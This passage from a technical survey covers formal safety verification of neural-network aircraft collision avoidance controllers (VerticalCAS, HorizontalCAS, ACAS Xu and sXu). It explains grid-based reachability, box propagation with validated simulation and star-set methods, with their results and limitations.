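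If the cells in this area are 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, the remaining shape touches eight of them. The analysis marks all eight in full, although the shape covers only about 40% of their area. In the next second it treats every state in those cells as possible.

One cell has become eight, but this growth is limited because neighbouring cells lead to many of the same cells, and the analysis marks each only once. The grid also limits the effect of branching, because the analysis records only which cells, previous advisories and values of tau are possible, rather than listing sequences of advisories, and the number of these possibilities is fixed in advance.

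### When the set stops changing

Once tau reaches zero, it stays there, because the intruder may then fly alongside the ownship indefinitely. After that, the analysis computes each set from the previous one by the same rule, with the same networks, motion bounds and places where new intruders can appear. If two successive sets are identical, every later set must be identical to them. If the analysis has found no NMAC by that point, it will therefore not find one at any later step.

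The final set contains no NMAC and no cycle leads out of it, so it is an invariant like the one in the safe-region proofs. An analyst had to derive that invariant from the equations of motion, but this one is computed automatically, which makes the method practical for turns.

A set could also repeat in a cycle instead of settling, and a cycle without an NMAC would be an equally valid proof. Because the grid is finite, the sequence must eventually settle or repeat, though in principle this could take impractically long. In all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance experiments, the set settled.

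### Results for VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS grid covers intruders up to 3,000 ft above or below the ownship and ownship climb or descent rates up to 2,500 ft/min. It has 380 altitude intervals, 43 climb-rate intervals and 40 one-second intervals of tau, for a total of 653,600 cells. The altitude intervals are narrowest near the ownship's own altitude, where an error could produce a false NMAC. The 52.5 million ReluVal queries took 5.54 CPU-hours, about 0.4 milliseconds each.

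The table's design assumed a random pilot response with a range of accelerations for each advisory, but the proof needed a narrower range at first. A designer can accept a combination of bad responses if its probability is low enough, but reachability analysis counts an NMAC as possible however unlikely it is. Julian and Kochenderfer began with 12.2 ft/s² for ordinary advisories, 13.4 ft/s² for strengthened ones and anything up to 3 ft/s² in either direction for COC. They then widened every range by an amount δ at both ends.

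| δ | Separation when tau reaches zero | Separation in the final set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | 530 ft | Safe |
| 1 ft/s² | 375 ft | 530 ft | Safe |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | 510 ft | Safe |
| 3 ft/s² | 200 ft | 510 ft | Safe |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | 420 ft | Safe |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | 420 ft | Safe |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | none | Not proved |

The separations are guaranteed minimums, and an NMAC requires a separation of less than 100 ft. With δ at zero, the set settled 29 seconds after tau reached zero.

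With δ set to 5 ft/s², the proof covers a pilot who responds to CL1500 by accelerating at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². This includes the full range assumed in the table's design, 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s². The proof also covers the full design range for the other climb and descent advisories, but not for COC, where it allows accelerations up to 8 ft/s² and the design allowed up to 10.7 ft/s².

In the companion preprint, Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks safe. These networks had hidden layers of 20 units instead of 25, and the proof assumed accelerations between g/4 and g/3 for ordinary advisories and up to g/8 for COC. When they allowed accelerations up to g/2, the reachable set overlapped the NMAC zone. The analysis stopped when tau reached zero, so it did not cover an intruder that stays alongside. They used the verifier Reluplex, which took 175 CPU-hours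 for 32.8 million queries, about 50 times as long per query as ReluVal in the later study.

Teuber and colleagues describe earlier work as having both proved and disproved the correctness of a VerticalCAS implementation in special cases. These proofs can be consistent with the thousands of violations that the safe-region studies found in VerticalCAS networks, because the studies did not all use the same networks or check the same property. A safe-region check covers every state in the region, including those that no encounter ever reaches, whereas the grid analysis covers only encounters that enter at the edge of the system's range. A network that would issue COC just before a collision is not dangerous if its earlier advisories always prevent that situation. The grid analysis also allows the pilot less freedom during COC, the advisory behind most of the violations that Julian and colleagues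 found.

### Results for HorizontalCAS

Step 3 is more complicated for turns because the coordinates are attached to the ownship, so every position in its frame rotates when it turns. Irfan, Julian and colleagues split the calculation into two parts in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. The first part uses the Dubins formulas to move both aircraft along their arcs for one second, at turn rates u_own and u_int. The ownship goes from the origin to (x_own, y_own), and the intruder from (x, y) to (x_int, y_int).

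The second part measures the intruder's position from the ownship's new place and heading:

x′ = (x_int − x_own) cos(u_own) + (y_int − y_own) sin(u_own)

y′ = (y_int − y_own) cos(u_own) − (x_int − x_own) sin(u_own)

ψ′ = ψ + u_int − u_own

Julian and Kochenderfer bound each term of the movement separately, add up the smallest values and the largest values, and then bound the rotation. This is quick, but the terms depend on the same heading and cannot all take their extreme values at once, so the resulting box is somewhat larger than necessary.

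The grid adds further over-approximation even when the turn is known exactly. Heading cells are one degree wide, so a weak turn of 1.5 degrees in one second shifts a cell so that it overlaps two others. The analysis must then cover two degrees of heading instead of one.

HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells, with the smallest near the NMAC region and along the approaches to it. Checking each cell for five advisories in 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. The analysis starts at a tau of 80 seconds by marking every cell. In each later second, it also marks the cells at the edge of the sensing range, in case an intruder appears that is already close in altitude but still far away horizontally.

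As tau falls, the networks' advisories clear an area around the ownship. When vertical separation is lost, this area extends well beyond the 500 ft NMAC circle, and the proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 ft. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds later, still without an NMAC.

This proof assumes exact turn rates and an intruder that flies perfectly straight. For strong turns, the published limits use 3.5 degrees per second instead of 3, and their signs for left and right are the reverse of those in the advisory definitions. The reversed signs are presumably a misprint.

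When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a small error in the turn rates, the reachable set included an NMAC. They saw two possible remedies, smaller cells or better networks, and tried the second. They lowered the penalty for alerts in the Markov decision process, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. These networks alert in a larger region and keep the aircraft further apart, but they also alert more often. With them, the proof held with an error of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates of both aircraft.

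This tolerance is small, since an aircraft turning at 0.2 degrees per second takes half an hour to complete a circle. The table was designed for an intruder turning at up to 1 degree per second and an ownship turning at up to 1.5 degrees per second during COC. HorizontalCAS could therefore be proved safe for only a narrow part of the behaviour it was designed for, whereas VerticalCAS could be proved safe for nearly its whole design range.

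The same tools can also show where the networks' decisions matter. Julian and Kochenderfer removed a circle of nearby intruder positions from the starting set and tested whether the networks could keep every remaining encounter safe. They chose the circle so that an ownship flying straight for t seconds would still be at least 2,000 ft from any intruder that began outside it. An NMAC was reachable for t = 20 seconds, but the encounter was provably safe for t = 24 seconds. The larger circle extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship, less than a quarter of the sensing range. Decisions made beyond it are not needed for safety, so an analyst could use much larger cells there.

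Julian and Kochenderfer also used the method to study slow pilot responses and sensor error, with mixed results.

### The networks compared with their table

In a 2020 follow-up, Irfan and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small unmanned aircraft. They trained 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units, on a table with 121 million states. The networks accept a range of speeds, but the closed-loop analysis fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s.

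They first tested the networks one run at a time. They sampled about 1% of the groups of table states that shared a best advisory, and checked whether the network gave that advisory everywhere between those states. The median network was correct in 99.66% of the tested volume, but the worst was correct in only 67%. Every network departed from the table in some states, so this test alone could not establish that the system was safe.

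The closed-loop analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells because the reachable set included a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With 34.6 million cells, it proved a separation of 1,000 ft for the same networks and flight model. The NMAC in the first analysis was therefore a product of the coarser grid and did not correspond to any possible encounter in the model.

Irfan and colleagues then ran the analysis on the original table, using the scores of the nearest table entry in place of a network. They first considered intruders that can appear at a distance either horizontally or vertically, then only those that begin at the ownship's altitude and at maximum horizontal range. Here δ is the error allowed in both aircraft's turn rates.

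| δ | Any distant start: networks | Any distant start: table | Same altitude: networks | Same altitude: table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0°/s | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3°/s | – | – | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4°/s | – | – | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5°/s | – | – | 820 ft | 460 ft |

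A guaranteed minimum separation below 500 ft means the analysis could not prove safety. The analysis proved the networks safe in every case where it proved the table safe, and in some cases where it could not. This is some evidence that compressing the table into networks had not made the logic more dangerous, at least at these speeds. It does not show that the networks keep aircraft further apart than the table does, because the figures are only guaranteed minimums and the analysis may have been more conservative for the table.

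### Where the method fails

Bak and Tran consider the HorizontalCAS analysis poor at finding counterexamples, because an NMAC in the reachable set may be spurious and the set does not contain a specific flight that could show whether it is real.

The mountain car problem gives an idea of how much the excess can weaken a guarantee. The analysis proved that the car always reaches its goal if random disturbances stay below a quarter of the engine's full effect. In 10,000 simulations with the worst disturbance at every step, the car still reached its goal with disturbances up to about half of the engine's full effect. The true limit may therefore be about twice what the method could prove.

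Smaller cells reduce the gap, but halving the width of three-dimensional cells in every direction produces eight times as many. In the car example, Julian and Kochenderfer refined only the cells that could lead back to themselves, since such a cell stays in the reachable set forever and the analysis can't show that the car leaves the cell.

For HorizontalCAS, smaller cells may not solve the problem of fast intruders. The initial trials with two equally fast aircraft failed. If an intruder flies directly behind the ownship on the same heading, with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, the gap widens by 15 ft every second. The motion bounds can then be almost 15 ft too large before they touch a cell nearer the ownship. At equal speeds the gap is constant, so there is no such margin. Even a tiny excess touches the next cell, and the analysis marks that whole cell as reachable.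 This repeats every second, so the computed intruder gains one cell per second on the ownship, although a real intruder would get no closer.

If the intruder can turn as sharply as the ownship, the danger is no longer just a product of the grid. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with at least as much control authority as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship into an NMAC.

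This makes it hard to extend the proof to the speeds of the ACAS Xu prototype. Dividing each speed range into bands of 100 ft/s would give 132 combinations. At the HorizontalCAS rate, the network queries alone would take about 30,000 CPU-hours, and each aircraft's position would still be uncertain by up to 100 ft after one second. In half of the combinations, the intruder's band is the same as the ownship's or faster. The proof thus succeeded in large part because HorizontalCAS uses fixed speeds. The grid method also took a lot of computation for what it covered. Bak and Tran later proved the same speed case for the larger prototype networks in 60.6 seconds, with rounded inputs.

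Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that an analysis is not fully sound if it checks only separate moments and ignores the time between advisories. This gap is harmless for HorizontalCAS. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so the distance between them can be at most 193 ft less than at the nearest check. If they are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check, they are always more than 850 ft apart.

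VerticalCAS has a smaller margin in its most relaxed case. Between two checks, an ownship accelerating at 18.4 ft/s² can come about 2 ft closer to the intruder's altitude than it is at either check. That is insignificant when the proved separation is 390 ft, but the proved separation is only 101 ft at a δ of 5 ft/s², so the proof does not strictly exclude a brief NMAC. For two prototype aircraft flying at 1,200 ft/s each, the half-second allowance would be 1,200 ft, which is more than the separation proved for HorizontalCAS.

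Clavière and colleagues also object that the method explores the entire state space although encounters can reach only part of it. In the HorizontalCAS study, ReluVal analysed all 74.1 million cells for all 40 networks, whether or not an encounter could reach a given cell with a given network in use.

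## 2020: Following boxes of encounters forward in continuous time

Clavière and colleagues saw two weaknesses in Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method, which checks only at whole seconds and analyses states that no encounter reaches. To avoid both, they start from the moment the ownship first detects an intruder, enclose the possible encounters in small boxes, and follow each box forward through continuous time. This gave the first sound closed-loop guarantee for the prototype ACAS Xu networks themselves, but only for one pair of speeds and 90.3% of the starting states.

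Clavière and colleagues, two of whom worked at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, chose to analyse the whole system because of how certification works. Aviation standards require a complete specification for each component and evidence that the component meets it. A network trained on examples has no such specification, because the examples give the right output only for the inputs they include. The researchers therefore specified nothing about the networks and checked only whether the aircraft and the networks together can reach an NMAC.

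### A box and a command

The method works with symbolic states, each of which combines a box of encounter states with the one command that the ownship is following. The box has five intervals, one each for the intruder's distance x to the ownship's right, its distance y ahead of the ownship, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks can run.

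In one of the paper's examples, x lies between −20 and 0 ft, y between 8,000 and 8,500 ft, and ψ between 3.10 and 3.14 rad. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, the intruder at 600 ft/s, and the command is COC. This symbolic state represents infinitely many encounters, all with an intruder almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship.

The command has to be part of the state because it determines both how the ownship moves and which network runs next. Most earlier closed-loop tools assumed a single network whose output is the command itself, so they could not handle a controller that switches between networks. Keeping one command per box also lets the analysis track which positions occur with which commands, instead of combining every position with every command and including combinations that never occur.

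The timing differs from Bak and Tran's. The controller reads the state at the start of each second, but the ownship doesn't act on the new command until one second later, because a real controller needs time to compute.

### One second of motion

For each symbolic state, the program DynIBEX computes where the aircraft can be during the next second. It uses validated simulation, a form of numerical integration that starts from a box of states and bounds its error. This produces boxes that are certain to contain every exact flight path from that box, rather than the single approximate path an ordinary simulation gives.

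It computes two boxes for each time step. One contains every state that the aircraft pass through during the step, and a tighter one contains the states at the end. For the example above, exact arithmetic gives these bounds:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −20 to 0 ft | 8,000 to 8,500 ft |
| At any time during the second | −45 to 0 ft | 6,700 to 8,500 ft |
| At the end | −45 to −1 ft | 6,700 to 7,201 ft |

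The analysis checks for an NMAC in the box covering the whole second, so it cannot miss a brief one between two advisories. It then carries only the smaller box for the end of the second into the next cycle.

The box for the whole second is 1,800 ft long, although the possible positions never span much more than 500 ft at any moment. Clavière and colleagues reduced this excess by dividing each second into ten steps, each with its own box. In the example, these boxes are about 630 ft long.

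The equations of motion on slides that Clavière and colleagues presented in November 2020 are

dx/dt = −v_int sin ψ

dy/dt = v_int cos ψ − v_own

dψ/dt = −u

where u is the ownship's turn rate. These equations are correct while the ownship flies straight. When it turns, the axes turn with it, which should add uy to the first equation and −ux to the second. The difference is large. If the intruder is 8,000 ft ahead, one second of strong left should move it about 419 ft to the right as seen from the ownship, but the equations on the slides leave this out.

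The omission may be only in the slides. If the software used the same equations as the slides, the published results are for turns that change the relative heading but not the direction to the intruder, and would not apply to the Dubins model.

### From a box to a list of advisories

The analysis must also find every advisory that the controller could choose for at least one encounter in the box. It does this in three stages, each using intervals instead of single numbers.

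The first stage converts x and y into the distance and direction that the networks expect. For the example box, ρ lies between 8,000 and about 8,500 ft, and θ between 0 and 0.0025 rad. ReluVal, the tool that also analysed the HorizontalCAS networks, then computes an interval for each of the five scores. The last stage compares these intervals to see which advisories could have the lowest score. Suppose the intervals are as follows:

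| Advisory | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Could be issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 12 | 20 | Yes |
| WL | 9 | 14 | Yes |
| WR | 16 | 22 | No |
| SL | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| SR | 21 | 25 | No |

Weak left never scores above 14, so weak right and strong right can never have the lowest score. The other three remain on the list.

Some advisories on such a list may be spurious, because the comparison treats the scores as if they varied independently. If the score for COC were always one point higher than the score for weak left, the network would never issue COC anywhere in the box. But the two intervals would still overlap, so the analysis would keep COC as a possibility.

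### Why the boxes multiply

Each advisory on the list creates a new symbolic state. In the example, one box becomes three, with the same position bounds but different commands, and the three move apart during the following second. With five advisories, the number of boxes can grow fivefold each cycle, so one starting box could produce almost 10 million after ten cycles.

Clavière and colleagues prevent this by joining boxes whenever their number exceeds a cap. The program finds the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats this until the number is no higher than the cap. The computing time then grows linearly with the number of cycles instead of exponentially.

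The new box also contains everything between the old ones. Suppose two boxes with the command strong left are both level with the ownship, one 1,300 to 1,500 ft to its left and the other 1,300 to 1,500 ft to its right. The box that joins them contains the ownship, so the analysis finds an NMAC even though the aircraft are at least 1,300 ft apart in every real encounter in the two old boxes.

The program also chooses which boxes to join somewhat crudely. It measures the distance between two centres by adding feet and radians without scaling, so a heading difference of one radian (57 degrees) counts no more than one foot of position. It may therefore join two nearby boxes whose intruders fly in very different directions, and containing both soon takes a much larger box.

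The cap cannot be lower than the number of commands, because the program never joins boxes with different commands. Clavière and colleagues set it to five, the lowest possible value. This made the analysis as fast, but also as imprecise, as joining can make it, so the program might have proved more encounters safe with a higher cap.

### Why the result is sound

Whether such a system can reach a collision is undecidable in general when the motion is nonlinear, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Clavière and colleagues therefore compute an over-approximation of the reachable states and prove by induction that it includes all of them.

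At the start, the boxes contain every possible starting state. Suppose that a real encounter is in one of the boxes, with the right command, at the start of some second. Validated simulation encloses everything the aircraft can do under that command during that second, so the box for that second contains the real flight path and the end box contains the real final state. The interval bounds enclose the real network scores, so the real next advisory is on the list. The encounter is therefore in one of the boxes at the start of the next second. Joining boxes doesn't affect the argument, because it only makes them larger.

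The analysis stops following a box once the whole box is outside sensor range. If every box leaves range without touching the NMAC zone, the encounter is safe until the intruder is out of range.

This guarantee is narrower than the one for HorizontalCAS, whose proof had no time limit because the reachable set stopped changing. But the forward method doesn't round anything to a fixed grid.

### The experiment

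In the test, the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder flies at 600 ft/s without turning. The ownship detects intruders at a distance of 8,000 ft, and the command at that moment is COC. Each analysis runs for 20 seconds.

The possible starting positions form a circle around the ownship. The starting set has to consist of many small boxes, because a single box around this circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft. For each arc, they divided the headings that point into the circle into 316 intervals of 0.01 rad, which gave 198,764 starting boxes.

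Each box is a separate problem, so the analyses are easy to run in parallel. If an analysis failed, the program halved the starting box in x, y and ψ and tried again with the eight smaller boxes. It did this up to twice, so one starting box could become as many as 64.

The whole computation took about 12 days on two 12-core processors and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting set. If only some pieces of a starting box were proved safe, the box counted in part toward that percentage.

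This figure counts some starting states in which no avoidance is necessary. The rule that the intruder's heading must point into the circle ignores the ownship's motion, so it allows an intruder that follows directly behind the ownship and can never catch up because it is 100 ft/s slower. At these speeds, the distance between the aircraft grows from the first moment in about 30% of the starting states. If the analysis proved all of these safe, it did the same for about 86% of the encounters in which the aircraft approach each other.

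The same rule leaves out an intruder ahead on the same heading. The ownship would catch up with it, but so slowly that the encounter would take much longer than 20 seconds.

The detection range of 8,000 ft is also short compared with the 60,760 ft that the networks accept. With that range and a one-second delay, even a perfect controller could not achieve full coverage. If the intruder approaches exactly head-on, the aircraft pass each other after 6.2 seconds, and the ownship can turn during only the last 5.2. A strong turn in that time moves it 490 ft to the side, just under the 500 ft it needs. Without the delay, it would move about 700 ft. Only very nearly head-on encounters are unavoidable in this way, so they account for very little of the missing 9.7%.

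### Intruders from the front left and right

Coverage was about 75% for intruders that appeared ahead and to the left or right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. The analysis also took longer for those parts of the circle, at about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of arc, compared with 1,000 seconds or less for the rest. Clavière and colleagues concluded that intruders from these directions may be more critical for the networks than an intruder directly ahead.

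The long computing times are weak evidence for that conclusion because they partly result from the failures. Each box that fails leads to eight more analyses and perhaps another 64 after that.

Another possible explanation is that the analysis accumulates more excess in longer encounters. An intruder on a collision course from straight ahead closes at 1,300 ft/s and arrives in 6.2 seconds, while one that appears 45 degrees to the left closes at 834 ft/s and takes 9.6 seconds. The slower encounter therefore includes more cycles in which the boxes grow, branch and join. The excess may be large enough for the boxes to touch the NMAC zone even if the networks handle the encounter well.

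The time limit may matter even more, because the algorithm counts an encounter as safe only if the intruder has left sensor range within 20 seconds. For example, an intruder might appear 60 degrees to the left and fly 60 degrees to the right of the ownship's heading. If neither aircraft turns, they never come closer than about 1,060 ft, but after 20 seconds the intruder is only 5,300 ft away and still within sensor range. The algorithm would therefore not prove this encounter safe, even though no collision occurs.

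If both aircraft always flew straight, about a quarter of the starting headings at that position would keep the intruder in range for more than 20 seconds. For an intruder that appears straight ahead, none would. This is close to the results, where about a quarter of the encounters from the front left and right remained unproved. The match could be partly a coincidence, because the avoidance turns change how long an encounter lasts. Clavière and colleagues do not report how many boxes failed because the intruder was still in range after 20 seconds.

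An unproved box may therefore contain a real collision, a spurious one or an encounter that lasts too long. The method does not produce a specific flight path that would show which. Clavière and colleagues suggested adding a search for unsafe trajectories to find real collisions among the unproved cases.

Replacing boxes with tighter shapes can also reduce the uncertainty. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later used star sets, which enclose slanted regions more tightly, to prove safety throughout small test regions with intruders approaching from the side.

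Clavière and colleagues saw practical uses for a partial proof. A monitor on the aircraft could detect an encounter that begins in an unproved box and hand control to a more robust system. Developers could also use the unproved regions to choose new training data. The problem is symmetric, and the results were nearly the same on the left and right. Clavière and colleagues took this as a reason for some trust in the networks, although it does not show that either side is safe.

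### SAMBA and the comparison with other tools

A 2021 version of the work, *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues), kept the same basic method but added another way to bound the network outputs. It could use either ReluVal or DeepPoly, which encloses each unit's output between linear bounds.

By 2022 the software was called SAMBA, and its developers had compared it with two other tools. *Verification of machine learning based cyber-physical systems* contains the full comparison, which Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) summarised in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*. They also described the system more formally as a hybrid automaton, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches. The model still accounted for the controller's computation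 time.

| Tool | Approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| VENMAS | Solves the problem exactly as a mixed-integer linear program | Works only for linear motion, and slows down sharply over long periods |
| NNV | Over-approximates with star sets and zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides | Spends most of its time on the motion |
| SAMBA | Over-approximates with validated simulation and bounds on the networks | Less precise than NNV |

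The test problems came from three systems: ACAS Xu, a vertical collision avoidance system called VCAS, and a cart balancing a pole. Each problem consisted of a starting state, some uncertainty around it and a time limit. Only some of the starting states would lead to a failure if the controller did nothing. VENMAS could handle only VCAS, since the other two systems have nonlinear dynamics.

At least one tool solved 219 of the 225 problems (97.3%). This percentage can't be compared with the earlier 90.3% because it combines results from three systems and counts selected problems instead of measuring how much of the starting set has a proof.

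Neither NNV nor SAMBA was better on every system. On VCAS, NNV performed better because its tighter sets ruled out more advisories, which left fewer branches to follow. This saved more work than the tighter sets added. SAMBA relies on heuristics such as joining to make up for its lower precision.

In the comparison, NNV spent 95% of its time analysing the motion and only 5% analysing the networks, so faster network verifiers would do little to speed it up on these problems. Analysing the whole system avoids the need to write a specification for the network, but it takes far more computation than analysing the network alone.

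### Checking the networks against their table

Irfan and colleagues also used ReluVal in 2020, for the ACAS sXu networks, but their closed-loop proof uses the cell method instead of forward boxes. Their finer grid had five times as many cells as the coarse one, but the average computing time per network rose only from about three hours to four. Small boxes suit ReluVal because it can often reach an answer for one without splitting it further.

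In their separate test of individual networks, Irfan and colleagues enclosed neighbouring table states with the same best advisory in boxes that contain no other table states. This left a median of about 71,000 boxes to check per network, instead of more than 810,000 points.

For each of 36,375 randomly chosen boxes, the verifier Marabou searched for an input where another advisory would score as well or better. If it found one, the program divided the box into four and checked each part, repeating this until the parts were small. The program could then calculate how much of the original box always received the right advisory. Half of the checks that finished within the standard time limit took at most three seconds, and three of the hardest needed 96 parallel threads.

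The networks use Cartesian coordinates but the table uses distance and direction, so a rectangular box in the table becomes a section of a ring. Irfan and colleagues replaced the section's curved sides with straight lines that stay inside it. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the advisory expected in that region, but the check skips narrow strips of the section. It also skips the areas between boxes, where the advisory changes and a small difference from the table is normal.

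Of the 45 networks tested, 41 gave the expected advisory in more than 95% of the sampled volume. The other five of the 50 networks were left out because their training data contained only COC. Across all the table's states, the 50 networks matched the table's advisory 94.4% of the time and needed 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table.

Clavière returned to the same comparison for ACAS Xu in a doctoral thesis. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), the thesis includes a method and a tool to show that a network-based controller correctly approximates the one it replaces. Clavière proposed using the results to build a hybrid controller that combines the networks with the original controller, so that it needs little memory but still behaves safely. The hybrid controller's safety would depend partly on the original table, which itself has no guarantee.

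## 2021 to 2022: Ten collision-course scenarios checked with star sets

Star sets keep linear relations between quantities, so they fit slanted shapes much more closely than boxes, which store a separate range for each quantity. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson, Bak, Tran and Hobbs used star sets to check the prototype networks in ten encounters with an intruder at the same altitude. They proved all ten safe with two tools, NNV and nnenum, but each proof covers only one combination of speeds and headings and a small area of starting positions.

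### What a star set is

A star set consists of a centre c, direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d

where the matrix C and the vector d hold the constraints. A star set can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides.

Two operations on star sets are exact and take little computation. The linear map x → Wx + b changes the centre c to Wc + b and each direction vector v to Wv, but leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting the set along a straight boundary only adds one constraint. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the linear map takes less work on a star set than on a shape stored as a list of its sides.

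Star sets enclose the intruder's possible positions more tightly than boxes when the ownship turns. In coordinates attached to the ownship, a strong turn rotates these positions by 3 degrees every second. If the positions fill a square, the smallest box around them after one second is 5% wider than the original. After ten such steps, each with a new box, the box is 64% wider and covers 2.7 times the area. A star set rotates with the positions, so its area stays the same.

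### Two ReLUs worked through

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to pass a star set through a ReLU network. Their example begins with a square in which α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that a layer with two units computes

x₁ = α₁ + α₂,  x₂ = α₁ − α₂

The square becomes a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The smallest box around the diamond has twice its area.

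The first ReLU replaces negative values of x₁ with zero. The exact method cuts the diamond at x₁ = 0, keeps the right half and flattens the left half onto the vertical axis. The second ReLU does the same to each piece at x₂ = 0. This produces four star sets, which together fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

If the next unit adds the two outputs, the largest possible sum is 2. A box around the outputs would allow both to be 2, for a sum of 4.

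The exact method can double the number of star sets at every unit, up to one for each pattern of active and inactive units. In practice, most units are always active or always inactive over a small set of inputs, so they add no star sets. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 star sets in one check of a prototype network. For very large networks, the exact method is still often infeasible, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026).

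A faster method keeps a single star set and allows some excess. For a unit whose input x ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, it introduces a new coefficient y for the output, with three constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. In the example, they limit the sum of the two outputs to 3, between the exact value of 2 and the 4 that the box gives.

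Tran and colleagues tested 17 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and an open-loop property that exact methods had shown to hold. The triangle method proved 14 of them, their version of DeepPoly proved six, and their version of a zonotope method proved five. The zonotope method took about a tenth of a second or less per check, while most of the star-set checks took about six seconds.

### Keeping the state and the command together

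In a closed loop, the relation between the state and the command also matters. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the controller issues u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The next state is then x/2, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that stores x and u as separate ranges would put it between −1.5 and 1.5.

A star set avoids this because x and u depend on the same coefficients α. Tran, Cai and colleagues used this property in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019) to prove that a car's emergency braking system was safe. An older method based on polyhedra had failed because its excess grew too quickly.

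ACAS Xu can issue only five advisories, so the analysis needs to keep track of which positions lead to which advisories. It can use the constraints accumulated in the network to identify which part of the set receives weak left and which part receives clear of conflict, and then cut the set where the advisory changes.

### Ten encounters

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues designed the encounters so that the aircraft would collide if neither turned. They chose the intruder's direction θ, distance ρ and speed, and the time to collision T, and then solved a triangle for the other values:

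sin|ψ| = ρ sin|θ| / (v_int T)

v_own = v_int sin(π − |θ| − |ψ|) / sin|θ|

The last column below gives the share of starting positions, within the study's uncertainty range, from which an NMAC would occur if both aircraft flew straight. These values follow from the published geometry.

| Scenario | Intruder starts | Distance (ft) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder's heading relative to ownship's | NMAC without a turn |
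|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 1,050 | 954.6 | 25° right | 100% |
| Intruder tail chase | Directly behind | 43,736 | 900 | 462.6 | Same | 10% |
| Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 200 | 100 | 21° left | Almost 0% |
| Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 600 | 204.9 | 31° right | 14% |
| Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 300 | 362.3 | 14° right | 14% |
| Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 750 | 609.3 | 36° left | 100% |
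| Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145 | 1,145.9 | 45° left | 26% |
| Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 450 | 636.2 | 43° left | 14% |
| Ownship tail chase | Directly ahead | 43,736 | 60 | 497.4 | Same | 10% |
| Head-on | Directly ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 | Opposite | 10% |

In the left abeam scenario, the intruder flies slightly faster than the ownship on a converging heading. Its speed along the ownship's direction of travel matches the ownship's, so it stays directly beside the ownship while closing sideways at 437 ft/s. The aircraft would meet after 100 seconds.

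In the right closing scenario, the intruder is ahead and to the right, and its path crosses in front of the faster ownship. In the head-on scenario, the aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,200 ft/s. Both scenarios would also end in a collision after 100 seconds.

Two scenarios have different timing. In the left closing scenario, the aircraft would take 437 seconds to meet. In the right gaining scenario, the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart at the published speeds. They would be on a collision course if the ownship flew at 116 ft/s instead of 100 ft/s.

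The ownship's starting position is uncertain by ±5,000 ft across its heading and ±200 ft along it. All other quantities are exact. In the head-on scenario, an ownship that starts 3,000 ft to one side would pass 3,000 ft from the intruder without maneuvering. Such positions test whether the networks steer a safe aircraft into danger, but not whether they can avoid a collision.

### How NNV handles the flight

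*NNV* (2020) describes a general tool that applies star sets to networks and to control systems with linear or nonlinear motion. The tool relies on CORA, a separate reachability toolbox, to handle the motion. This setup can't directly convert map coordinates into the distance and angles that the networks need, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues expressed the conversion as equations of motion.

Their model has nine variables. Six are the positions and headings of the two aircraft, and the other three are ρ, θ and ψ. Write Δx and Δy for the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and Δx′ and Δy′ for their rates of change. In simplified form, the three additional equations for a straight-flying intruder are

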